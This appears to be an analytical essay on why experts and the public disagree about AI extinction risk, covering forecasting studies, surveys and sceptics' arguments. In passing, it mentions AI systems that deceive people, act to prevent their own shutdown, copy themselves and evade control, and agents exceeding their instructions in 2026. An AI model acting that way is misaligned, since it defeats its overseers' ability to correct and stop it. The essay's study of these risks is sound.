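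Experts disagree widely when asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction by a given date. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg answered between 60 and 80 percent. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

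### What the sceptics expect after 2100

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 22 people together to find out why such estimates differ so much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The 11 people in the "concerned" group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The 11 sceptics were two specialists and nine superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting many kinds of events.

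The participants read, made forecasts and argued online for eight weeks. Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that began before 2100 and kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed 99 percent of people would not count if the survivors eventually recovered.

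| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

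The sceptics barely changed their estimates over eight weeks of argument, and several concerned participants who lowered theirs did so for other reasons, such as policymakers' growing attention to AI. At the end, the concerned group's estimate for 2100 was still more than 160 times the sceptics', but its estimate for a thousand-year period was only a third higher. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over a long enough period.

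Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about when the harm will come. One sceptic said his view would be "substantially different" if the question concerned the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. But the last question in the table also covered more outcomes than the first, including the human population falling by half and average well-being below 4 out of 10. Some of the agreement must come from this wider definition, since a sceptic who thinks AI will make people miserable but never wipe them out could answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the last. We can't tell from the results how much of the narrowing is due to the extra nine centuries.

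Both groups also gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, though people commonly assume they disagree about this. The sceptics expected AI to take about 350 more years after that to become the main force in the world. Some argued that machines would also need physical abilities to do great harm, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people. The institute says it has yet to explain the gap.

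The two displacement dates are hard to read as dates for harm, because participants didn't all regard displacement as bad. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, asked whether the question covered people who defer to AI advisers that truly serve their interests, or people who gradually turn themselves into machines. An optimist might give an early date for either.

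The project also looked for events by 2030 that would bring the two groups' estimates closer together. The best candidate was a finding by METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or by a similar organisation, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The sceptics gave this finding a 1 percent chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. The concerned group gave it a 25 percent chance and said they would lower their estimate from 25 to about 23 percent if there were no such finding by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues expected that learning the outcome would, on average, remove only about 5 percent of the disagreement.

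Most of the remaining disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began with the many large animals that died out after humans arrived on their continents, and put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. The sceptics' habit can mislead, as it did the flood-plain residents Kates studied, who also expected the future to resemble what they had seen. The concerned group's habit can mislead too, because people tend to overrate the probability of a long chain of events.

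Several of the sceptics still thought their own estimates were worryingly high, so it would be unfair to call them complacent. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Even 0.12 percent is 12,000 times the rough limit Price proposed for a danger to the species. The study had only 22 participants, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is among experts.

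### Whether sceptical experts know the arguments

Some people who worry about AI attribute expert scepticism to many researchers never having studied the case for concern. In a 2025 survey, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts whether they had heard of "instrumental convergence", the hypothesis that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue similar intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that only 21 percent had, although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

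Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. As with the public's scores on the AI quiz, it isn't clear whether knowledge leads to worry or the reverse. The term comes from the AI safety literature, so an expert could know the idea that a machine might resist being switched off without knowing its name. Most of the 78 percent evidently reached their view without knowing the term.

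The anonymous blog Intelligibberish concludes that most researchers aren't worried because they haven't studied the question. The forecasting study suggests this isn't the whole explanation. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group, and both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. The sceptics still raised their estimate of the chance of catastrophe by only 0.02 percentage points. However, most of them were professional forecasters, and AI researchers might respond differently to the same reading.

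### Experts compared with the public

Experts generally expect AI to do more, and sooner, than the public does. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. The institute also collects forecasts from the public. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71 percent of the forecasts. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10 percent.

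In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate 71 things AI might do or cause for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. On average, experts rated the scenarios as more likely, less risky, more beneficial and more positive overall than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging overall value. The two groups largely agreed about medical diagnosis and criminal use of AI, but differed more over letting AI decide court cases or make political decisions.

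The public thus expects the technology later than experts do, but expects the harm sooner. Menon and Zhang's experiment on job losses suggests that even if people came to expect AI as early as experts do, they might not share the experts' view of its dangers.

Neither experts nor the public are an obvious standard for judging the other. Experts know more about what AI can do, but they may know no more than anyone else about court procedure. They have also chosen to work on AI, and people who see more benefit in a technology often see less risk in it. Brauner's team notes that research on other technologies has found this pattern too. A 2025 Pew survey found a gap in the same direction, with 56 percent of AI experts and 17 percent of American adults expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years.

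### Current forecasts and how earlier ones fared

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption, the dates would be later. The experts' figures imply a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80 percent, so their even-odds date must be later than 2050.

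By contrast, in July 2026 the median forecast for the "first general AI system" on the forecasting website Metaculus, from about 1,900 forecasters, was October 2032. Definitions don't obviously explain the difference. The institute's panel considers a demanding standard, AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, but Metaculus requires a machine that can also assemble a complicated model car. People who choose to forecast AI on a website may be more impressed by recent progress than the panel is.

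The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027. In November 2025 its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, said progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave "around 2030" as his estimate. In April 2026 the group estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Exponential growth bias would lead people to underestimate where this trend ends up, but only if it continues.

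*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI is on track to do most AI research within a few years, which might compress years of advances into months. In a survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, 22.3 percent said AGI had already arrived and another 24.3 percent expected it within two years, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. However, 52.4 percent thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. The survey counted a system as AGI if it matched a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, a much lower standard than AI Impacts' "every task".

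Forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. His forecast about the technology held up better than his advice about jobs, since AI became much better at interpreting scans but hospitals still employ radiologists.

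Since about 2020, forecasts of AI progress have more often proved too slow than too fast. The researchers who answered AI Impacts' first survey expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but ordinary chatbots could do it by 2023. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

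That result counts somewhat against the superforecasters, who made up most of the sceptical group in the later study. But they could expect too little progress in mathematics without underestimating the risk of extinction, which also depends on what goals AI systems develop and how governments respond. When the institute reviewed the tournament in 2025, it found no clear relation between the accuracy of participants' short-term forecasts and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was.

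## Published arguments that AI catastrophe is too far off to work on

People who want to postpone work on AI catastrophe need both a late forecast and an argument that the date is a reason to wait. Most such arguments have appeared in interviews, magazine essays and social media posts. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, noticed that academics had published few careful versions, and rewrote three of the most common arguments as premises and conclusions. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

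Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, cover many more arguments in less depth. They sort the arguments by the type of mistake they think each one involves, and put the claim that the danger is too distant under "Crux of Time Illusion". Their survey is useful for finding sceptical arguments but poor for judging them, because its headings already label each one a mistake.

### The Mars remark

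Andrew Ng's comparison of dangerous AI with overpopulation on Mars was more careful than the short version people usually repeat. In the 2015 interview, which *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* quotes at length, he imagined that in hundreds of years people on Mars might be dying of pollution, and that someone might ask how he could fail to care. He answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now", without denying that the problem could become serious. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he also said he saw no "realistic path" from the AI of the time to the disasters that people like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were talking about.

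The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which lists the ways people in his field deny the risk. He treats the Mars remark as a variation on "too soon to worry". In the passage that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, he calls the analogy false because nobody is likely to try moving billions of people to Mars, while researchers already devote huge resources to making AI more capable. He instead compares their work to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

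Russell is right about the analogy, but his version doesn't answer Ng's point about productive work. Future colonists know they will need air, so engineers can start designing a supply. Ng thought AI researchers in 2015 had nothing so definite to work on, and only examples of useful work could show he was wrong.

Ng took some harms from AI seriously even while making the comparison. He repeated it at a conference in March 2016, where he also predicted that robots would take people's jobs (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). A year later he complained that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of job displacement (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

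His estimates have shortened since then. In 2017 he thought AI might take hundreds or thousands of years to become sentient, and he gave the same range for general intelligence in *Stanford's Robot Makers*, an undated Stanford News interview. By February 2026 he was calling AGI "decades away". A problem that is centuries away can reasonably wait for later generations, but many people alive today will still be alive in a few decades. The change therefore weakens his argument that the problem is too distant to work on, though it doesn't affect his claim that nobody can do productive work yet.

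### Ridicule, labels and demands for certainty

Ng's joke came with an argument, but some ridicule doesn't. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), an earlier survey with the same main title, collects insults that critics have aimed at AI safety researchers, including "alchemists" and "AI weenies" who fear a "nerd Apocalypse". One way to tell ridicule from argument is to ask what evidence would make the speaker take the remark back. Ng would have to withdraw his claim that there is no realistic path if someone found one, but no discovery about AI could refute "AI weenies". Jensen Huang's label "science fiction" has the same fault unless it comes with a reason why the scenario can't happen.

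Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy describe sceptics who argue that nobody needs to worry about AI yet because nobody understands intelligence or consciousness. But ignorance about how minds work isn't evidence that the danger is far off. Someone who doesn't know when something will happen should allow for it happening early as well as late.

The two authors make a similar demand when they suggest asking doubters to prove that superintelligence, another name for superhuman AI, could never arise. Nobody can prove either that it could never arise or that it is coming. They also compare waiting with buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning. People buy extinguishers because fires are fairly common and extinguishers work on them. For the comparison to hold, an AI catastrophe would have to be fairly likely and early work would have to help prevent it. Their suggestion that a lack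 of education explains the lack of urgency doesn't fit the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics, who studied the case for concern and weren't persuaded.

### "Nowhere near"

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has long argued that current AI is nowhere near human intelligence. In May 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he wrote that someone should have the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before anyone urgently works out how to control AI much smarter than people.

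The cat is partly a joke, but LeCun is also making a testable claim. He thinks large language models lack a proper understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and that more data and computing power won't supply these. If he is right, human-level AI will need new designs. Others have made similar but broader claims. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, thinks people who worry about AI confuse real advances in one aspect of the field with the far larger task of building a mind with a will of its own.

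If LeCun is right, language models will stop improving before they reach human ability, however large they become. He is probably wrong if they keep acquiring abilities he thought they couldn't have. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy replied in 2023 that the systems of the time did not yet seem to have hit a limit. A limit could still appear later.

Even if the diagnosis is correct, we can't tell from it when the missing idea will be found. It might take fifty years, or a student might find it next spring. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that scientific breakthroughs can bring large improvements in a short time. LeCun himself said in October 2024 that it would take years, if not a decade, to get the designs he favours working. That isn't long for writing an international treaty or solving a hard research problem.

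The argument also covers only harms that need a very capable machine. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine Noema, argues that flawed and not very intelligent systems are more likely than superintelligent ones to cause mass death, for instance if a country connects one to its nuclear weapons. Richards and colleagues are sceptics too, but they see the limits of current AI as part of the danger.

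LeCun's opinion of language models hasn't changed, but at the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds AI on other principles. If he is right about language models and his company succeeds, he will have removed his main reason for thinking that human-level AI is far off.

### Working on what nobody can see yet

The computer scientist Michael Littman made Ng's point about productive work in a 2015 interview, which Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote. He compared AGI safety research to trying to engineer airbags before anyone had thought of cars. LeCun has similarly said that nobody in 1925 could have made long-haul passenger jets safe, because the turbojet did not exist. Richards and colleagues add that "the unknowns grow exponentially" as forecasts reach further ahead, which they think makes planning around them impractical.

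The argument that it is too early to work on AI catastrophe has considerable merit. An engineer who wanted to make cars safer in 1880 might have designed a better brake for horse-drawn carriages. If researchers guess wrongly about how advanced AI will work, they can waste years on a method that doesn't apply to it, and a government that makes the same mistake can pass a harmful law.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that AI safety researchers have already published a great deal. This is a weak reply, since people can publish many papers on a badly chosen problem. Their more convincing argument is that we may be able to prepare for something even if it is hard to predict. Governments can decide who has the authority to order a dangerous system shut down, and companies can agree to report accidents, without knowing how the system works.

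The sceptics' positions are also milder than the claim that AI catastrophe is too far off to work on. Littman did not object to raising awareness and scoping out possibilities, but he thought it futile to propose specific mechanisms. Richards and colleagues say that research on existential risk should continue, and cite work on detecting manipulative behaviour as an example that would bring benefits soon.

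The comparison with cars is also weaker now than it was in 2015, when no system resembled the AI people feared. Researchers can now experiment on systems that deceive people or act to prevent their own shutdown, two abilities that the pollsters in the 2025 survey of opinions on advanced AI listed as already real. Littman's argument depends on there being nothing relevant to study, which is now much harder to defend, even though today's models may turn out to be as poor a guide to later ones as the horse carriage was to the car. The argument still works against writing detailed safety rules for a machine that nobody knows how to build.

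### How long preparation takes

Russell also argues that when to start preparing for a danger depends on how long the preparation will take as well as how far off the danger is. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he writes, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take.

An invented example shows how the two interact. Suppose that dangerous AI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already, and that preparing for it takes ten years of work. The chance that it arrives before the work is finished is

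1 − (1 − p)^(w + n)

where p is the yearly chance of arrival, w is the number of years people wait before starting and n is the number of years the work takes. Starting now gives 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 percent. Waiting five years gives 1 − 0.95^15, or 54 percent.

These figures are illustrative, and a sceptic would reject several of the premises. The table shows how changing one premise at a time affects the chance of being unprepared.

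| Premises | Start now | Wait five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% yearly chance, ten years of work | 40% | 54% |
| 2% yearly chance | 18% | 26% |
| 0.5% yearly chance | 5% | 7% |
| No chance for twenty years, then 5% a year | 0% | 0% |
| 5% yearly chance, but waiting cuts the work to four years | 40% | 37% |

Someone who thinks the yearly chance is very low can accept the formula and still see little point in hurrying. In 2015, Ng would have chosen something like the fourth row, because he saw no path to dangerous AI and expected any such path to be very long. On that premise, waiting five years does no harm. But choosing that row requires confidence that the danger can't arrive early, which is a much stronger position than not knowing how it would arrive.

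Littman would probably prefer the last row. If researchers will work much faster once they can see the technology, waiting can leave people better prepared. If the work would take ten years starting now, a five-year wait helps only if it cuts the work by more than half. Waiting might save that much time in designing a safety mechanism for a new kind of machine, but it is unlikely to do so in negotiating a treaty or training inspectors, which take time whatever the machine looks like.

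A sceptic might also object that being unprepared need not lead to catastrophe, since AI could arrive early and turn out to be harmless, or people might manage to improvise. These possibilities reduce the expected harm, but they don't make it safer to start late.

The example also leaves out the cost of the work. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the argument that people lose very little by starting early if the dangers are easy to avert, and lose much by starting late if the dangers are difficult but possible to avert. This is persuasive for a few research grants but less so for a ban on large AI systems, which would be expensive from the first day.

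### Checkpoints on the way

Some sceptics accept that superintelligent AI could be dangerous but think people will have plenty of chances to stop it. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a malevolent and tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice if AI were causing their extinction and would turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues, who quote both men, say that by 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk himself, though he was thinking of people misusing it.

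The fullest version is the one in Noema. Richards and colleagues start from how one species causes the extinction of another. It competes for the same resources, it hunts or over-consumes the other species, or it alters the environment. They argue that AI can't yet do any of these:

- People supply AI with energy, chips and networks. A superintelligence could do without people only if machines ran the mines, ships, power stations and chip factories, and each major step towards that would give people a chance to intervene.
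- AI can't hunt people unless someone gives it autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction. If governments were building such weapons, the authors say, everyone should do all they could to stop them.
- AI affects the climate mainly through the energy it uses, and "data centers do not build themselves".

They conclude that people "will know in advance" when the risk is becoming more credible. They think that, until then, superintelligent AI doesn't deserve the same priority as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

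The essay's premises are unusually easy to check. Anyone can look at how much of a chip factory runs without people, or whether robots are still improving more slowly than software, as the authors expected. Its supporting arguments are weaker. The authors suspect that most AI researchers would not want AI research stopped or tightly controlled, and infer that these researchers must consider extinction only a remote possibility. But a researcher may think the risk is serious and still believe that resigning would only hand the job to someone else.

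They also use asteroids as an example, but for the opposite purpose from Russell's. They say society spends little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is improbable. Society can safely spend so little partly because astronomers have searched for the largest asteroids near the Earth and calculated their orbits. That search is itself a checkpoint, and it required people to build telescopes first.

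Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before a superintelligence exists and those after, and have little hope for the later ones because a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems, copy itself to other computers, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage. Part of this argument relies too heavily on the definition. Knowing that a machine is much better than people at persuasion isn't enough to estimate how quickly it could replace the world's power-station workers, and it would have a reason to keep them alive until it did.

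A machine's need for people would give them some protection against extinction. But existential risk usually also includes a permanent loss of control, and a machine could keep people alive because it needs them and still decide what happens to them, as a farmer does with his cows. Swoboda and colleagues don't make this objection because they limit existential risk to extinction.

They find the earlier checkpoint, deciding not to build a dangerous AI at all, more promising. To use it, people would have to recognise the danger in time and then agree to stop. They might miss the danger, because new AI models have shown abilities their developers didn't predict, and tools for examining a model's inner workings can give explanations that are plausible but wrong. Agreement may also be hard to reach. The paper's example is from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking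 companies to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months, and no leading company did so.

Companies may have ignored the letter because they didn't think the models of 2023 were dangerous, in which case it doesn't show how they would respond to a model they did think was dangerous. But the letter also gives no reason to think they will stop when the danger is real. A company that would lose money by stopping has a reason to decide that a warning is false.

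The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a version of the argument that depends less on foresight. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote him as expecting AI to fail in smaller ways before it fails in ways that could cause extinction, and as presuming that people will learn from the smaller failures. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions fit the first part of his prediction. The second part depends on whether companies fix the causes of these failures or only the symptoms. Shah was working on the problem when he gave this view, so he evidently didn't consider it a reason not to work on it.

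Having several checkpoints also helps less than it might seem, because they can all fail for the same reason. If each of five checkpoints has a 70 percent chance of stopping a dangerous system, and they fail independently, the chance of the system getting past all of them is only about 0.2 percent. But if commercial pressure makes people ignore the first warning, it will probably make them ignore the second as well. In the extreme case, where the checkpoints either all fail or all work, the chance is 30 percent.

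The checkpoints argument gives some reason to hope that people can prevent a catastrophe, but it doesn't support postponing the work. A checkpoint is useful only if someone has decided beforehand what to measure, what result counts as a warning and who can order a stop. Pinker's advice also depends on work done beforehand, because people can't avoid building a dangerous machine unless they know which machines are dangerous.

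### Slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for patience on economic grounds in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. In their account, faster invention by researchers does little to speed up the later stages, in which companies turn new methods into products and people and organisations slowly change how they work to use them.

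Their main historical example is electric power. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity did little to raise measured productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers before they gained much from it. They see signs of a similar delay with AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

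They expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant that the doctor had already spotted the infection. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to be cautious. The essay also argues that an AI system would have to prove itself in less critical work long before anyone let it make important decisions.

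This argument differs from LeCun's, although people often combine them. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor said that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 shouldn't win anyone over to their view. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if the technology improves quickly. They think this will hold even if AI improves its own design, because the obstacles are outside the technology.

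They conclude from this that planning should look only so far ahead. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they say, people could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. They see no need to plan for anything beyond a world in which AI is much more advanced than now but people still control it, and would leave later questions until that world arrives.

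The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, disputes six claims from *AI as Normal Technology* in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. These include the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects to the name instead. It argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI gradually becomes able to replace people in much of what they do within a few decades. The name can make that future seem less strange than *AI as Normal Technology* itself describes it.

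The evidence from electricity and working hours supports Narayanan and Kapoor fairly well on jobs. That support is less certain if an AI could do the reorganising itself, since factories took decades to adapt to electricity partly because people had to work out how. Their argument is also weak against harms that don't depend on adoption. They hold that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, but a system could do damage while its developers were still testing it, or after a thief had copied it, even if hospitals were slow to adopt AI.

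Narayanan and Kapoor have made testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. When the AI Futures Project asked what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be pretty much like 2025. They also admit that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale", which is a reason for governments not to rely entirely on their view, even if it is the most likely one. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to develop a measurement project that would warn when AI agents reach the abilities needed to transform a field of work.

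Their argument is narrower than some people who cite it may think. A reviewer for the law journal Jotwell points out that it doesn't apply to laws against the harms of current AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan still held their position on the economy but had made clear that it doesn't cover misuse. In a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, published in *AI as Normal Technology*, they acknowledged that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before causing harm. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared its defences.

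They still oppose what they call extraordinary intervention, such as stopping companies from releasing models because of harms that haven't happened yet. They point out that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had enriched uranium as a bottleneck, and that AI has nothing comparable, since rivals can match the best models within months. Although they are two of the best-known sceptics, they want governments to start spending heavily now on resilience to catastrophic misuse, meaning defences spread across society that don't depend on keeping AI out of the wrong hands. They warn that governments that neglect this may be forced into harsher and less effective measures later.

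## Published arguments that talk of extinction hides present harms

Ng and LeCun consider warnings about AI catastrophe premature. Other critics think the warnings do damage, because a minister or journalist who spends an hour on extinction has an hour less for fraud or biased decisions. Critics usually combine this claim, the distraction hypothesis, with two others: that AI companies gain from talk of remote danger, and that such talk leaves out the people AI harms now, who are often poor or live in other countries. Any of the three claims could be true even if the other two are false.

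### How the charge grew

In *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016), Crawford and Calo criticised what researchers, rather than the public, were paying attention to. The pair, who had helped organise four White House workshops on AI that year, were worried that hospitals and courts already used AI without any agreed way to measure its lasting effects on people. One of their examples was software that judges used to predict reoffending, which ProPublica journalists had found was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as white ones. Another was a system for predicting complications of pneumonia, which told doctors to send asthma patients home even though such patients are at high risk. The system had learned from the hospital's records of people who needed further care, and asthma patients rarely appeared in them because the hospital had always sent them straight to intensive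 care.

Crawford and Calo said that hypothetical situations had come to dominate public debate. But they meant puzzles about whom a driverless car should kill as well as machines that destroy humanity, and they called such thought experiments valuable but not sufficient. Someone who takes extinction seriously could accept all of this and respond by giving more money to the research Crawford and Calo wanted.

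The argument became much more hostile in 2023. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *Nature*'s editorial followed in June. Price quotes the editors as comparing the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" and claiming that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the discussion.

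Ryan Calo, a law professor, returned to the subject in an essay for Undark, a science magazine. In 2016 he had blamed a gap in research methods. Now he suggested that market forces had helped produce the statement, although he believed most of the signatories he knew were sincere. He also thought the risk of extinction was low.

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender went further in their Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They compared chatbots to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, and called all-powerful rogue machines a "fantasy". If they are right about the technology, time spent on extinction is wasted even if it takes no attention from present harms. The distraction hypothesis doesn't depend on whether they are right, because a warning about a real danger can also distract from other harms. The incidents of 2026,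 in which AI agents acted outside their instructions, make it harder to call every loss of control imaginary, but they aren't evidence that people pay enough attention to wrongful arrests.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres object to the pursuit of AGI itself. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for a group of ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, that they trace to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They say people who build AGI use the language of "safety" to evade accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups. The ancestry of an idea can't show whether a machine could escape human control. But Gebru and Torres also recommend building systems for defined tasks, for which researchers can develop safety protocols, instead of one meant to do everything. Many people who fear extinction would also welcome that approach.

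### Whether attention runs out

Calo grants that people could in theory attend to both present and future dangers, but says that in practice "money and attention are finite". He thinks the statement's use of the word "priority" implies this. The signatories could answer that they asked for extinction risk to be a priority alongside other risks. The Center for AI Safety said in its press release that it was crucial to address harms people already feel, and the statement's preamble mentioned a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks", according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). But the statement could still distract from present harms, whatever the signatories intended, because most people probably saw only the sentence itself, which mentions no other danger from AI.

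Attention is limited on a newspaper's front page but can grow across a whole society, which makes the claim hard to test. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month on the dangers of AI, 80 of them about present harms. After a warning about extinction, they publish 200, including 100 about present harms. A critic can point out that the share fell from 80 to 50 percent, and a defender that the number rose by 20. To find out whether the warning displaced anything, we would have to know how many articles about present harms newspapers would have published without it. If they would have published 150, perhaps because a popular new chatbot had made people curious, the warning displaced 50. If they would have published 90, it added 10.

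In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) conclude from interviews with 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 that the dominant stories about AI "distract and mislead" the public. They say that they studied what these scholars believed about the stories, not the stories themselves. The interviews show that the complaint was common among academics well before the companies signed anything.

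On the other side, Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that search interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady and that organisations working on it continued to receive money. This counts against an outright fall in attention, but attention to present harms might still have grown faster without the warnings. Swoboda's team concedes that some trade-offs are likely. For instance, removing biased and toxic material from a model's training data helps with present harms but may do nothing to prevent extinction, so a company with one team of engineers has to choose which problem to work on. Experiments can compare attention with and without the warnings by withholding them from some participants.

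### The people harmed now

The critics describe harm to particular people, whereas a warning about extinction has no particular victims to describe because everyone would die. Hanna and Bender mention people the police wrongly arrest, workers who lose wages to management software, and speakers of languages other than English who face hate speech and misinformation. They also describe the contractors who label disturbing material so that chatbots will avoid it. Timnit Gebru's institute studies such workers, many of them in poorer countries. She told TIME that people like to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, and called this part of "a concerted effort to hide what's going on".

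These critics are also accusing experts of distancing. They think prosperous experts notice a harm that is remote in time, because it could reach them, but miss present harms to people who are geographically or socially distant from them. Evidence that the experts say little about data workers would not be enough to prove this, because rich countries neglected working conditions in poor ones long before anyone worried about AI. The critics would have to show that these workers get less help because of the talk of extinction, or would get more if it stopped.

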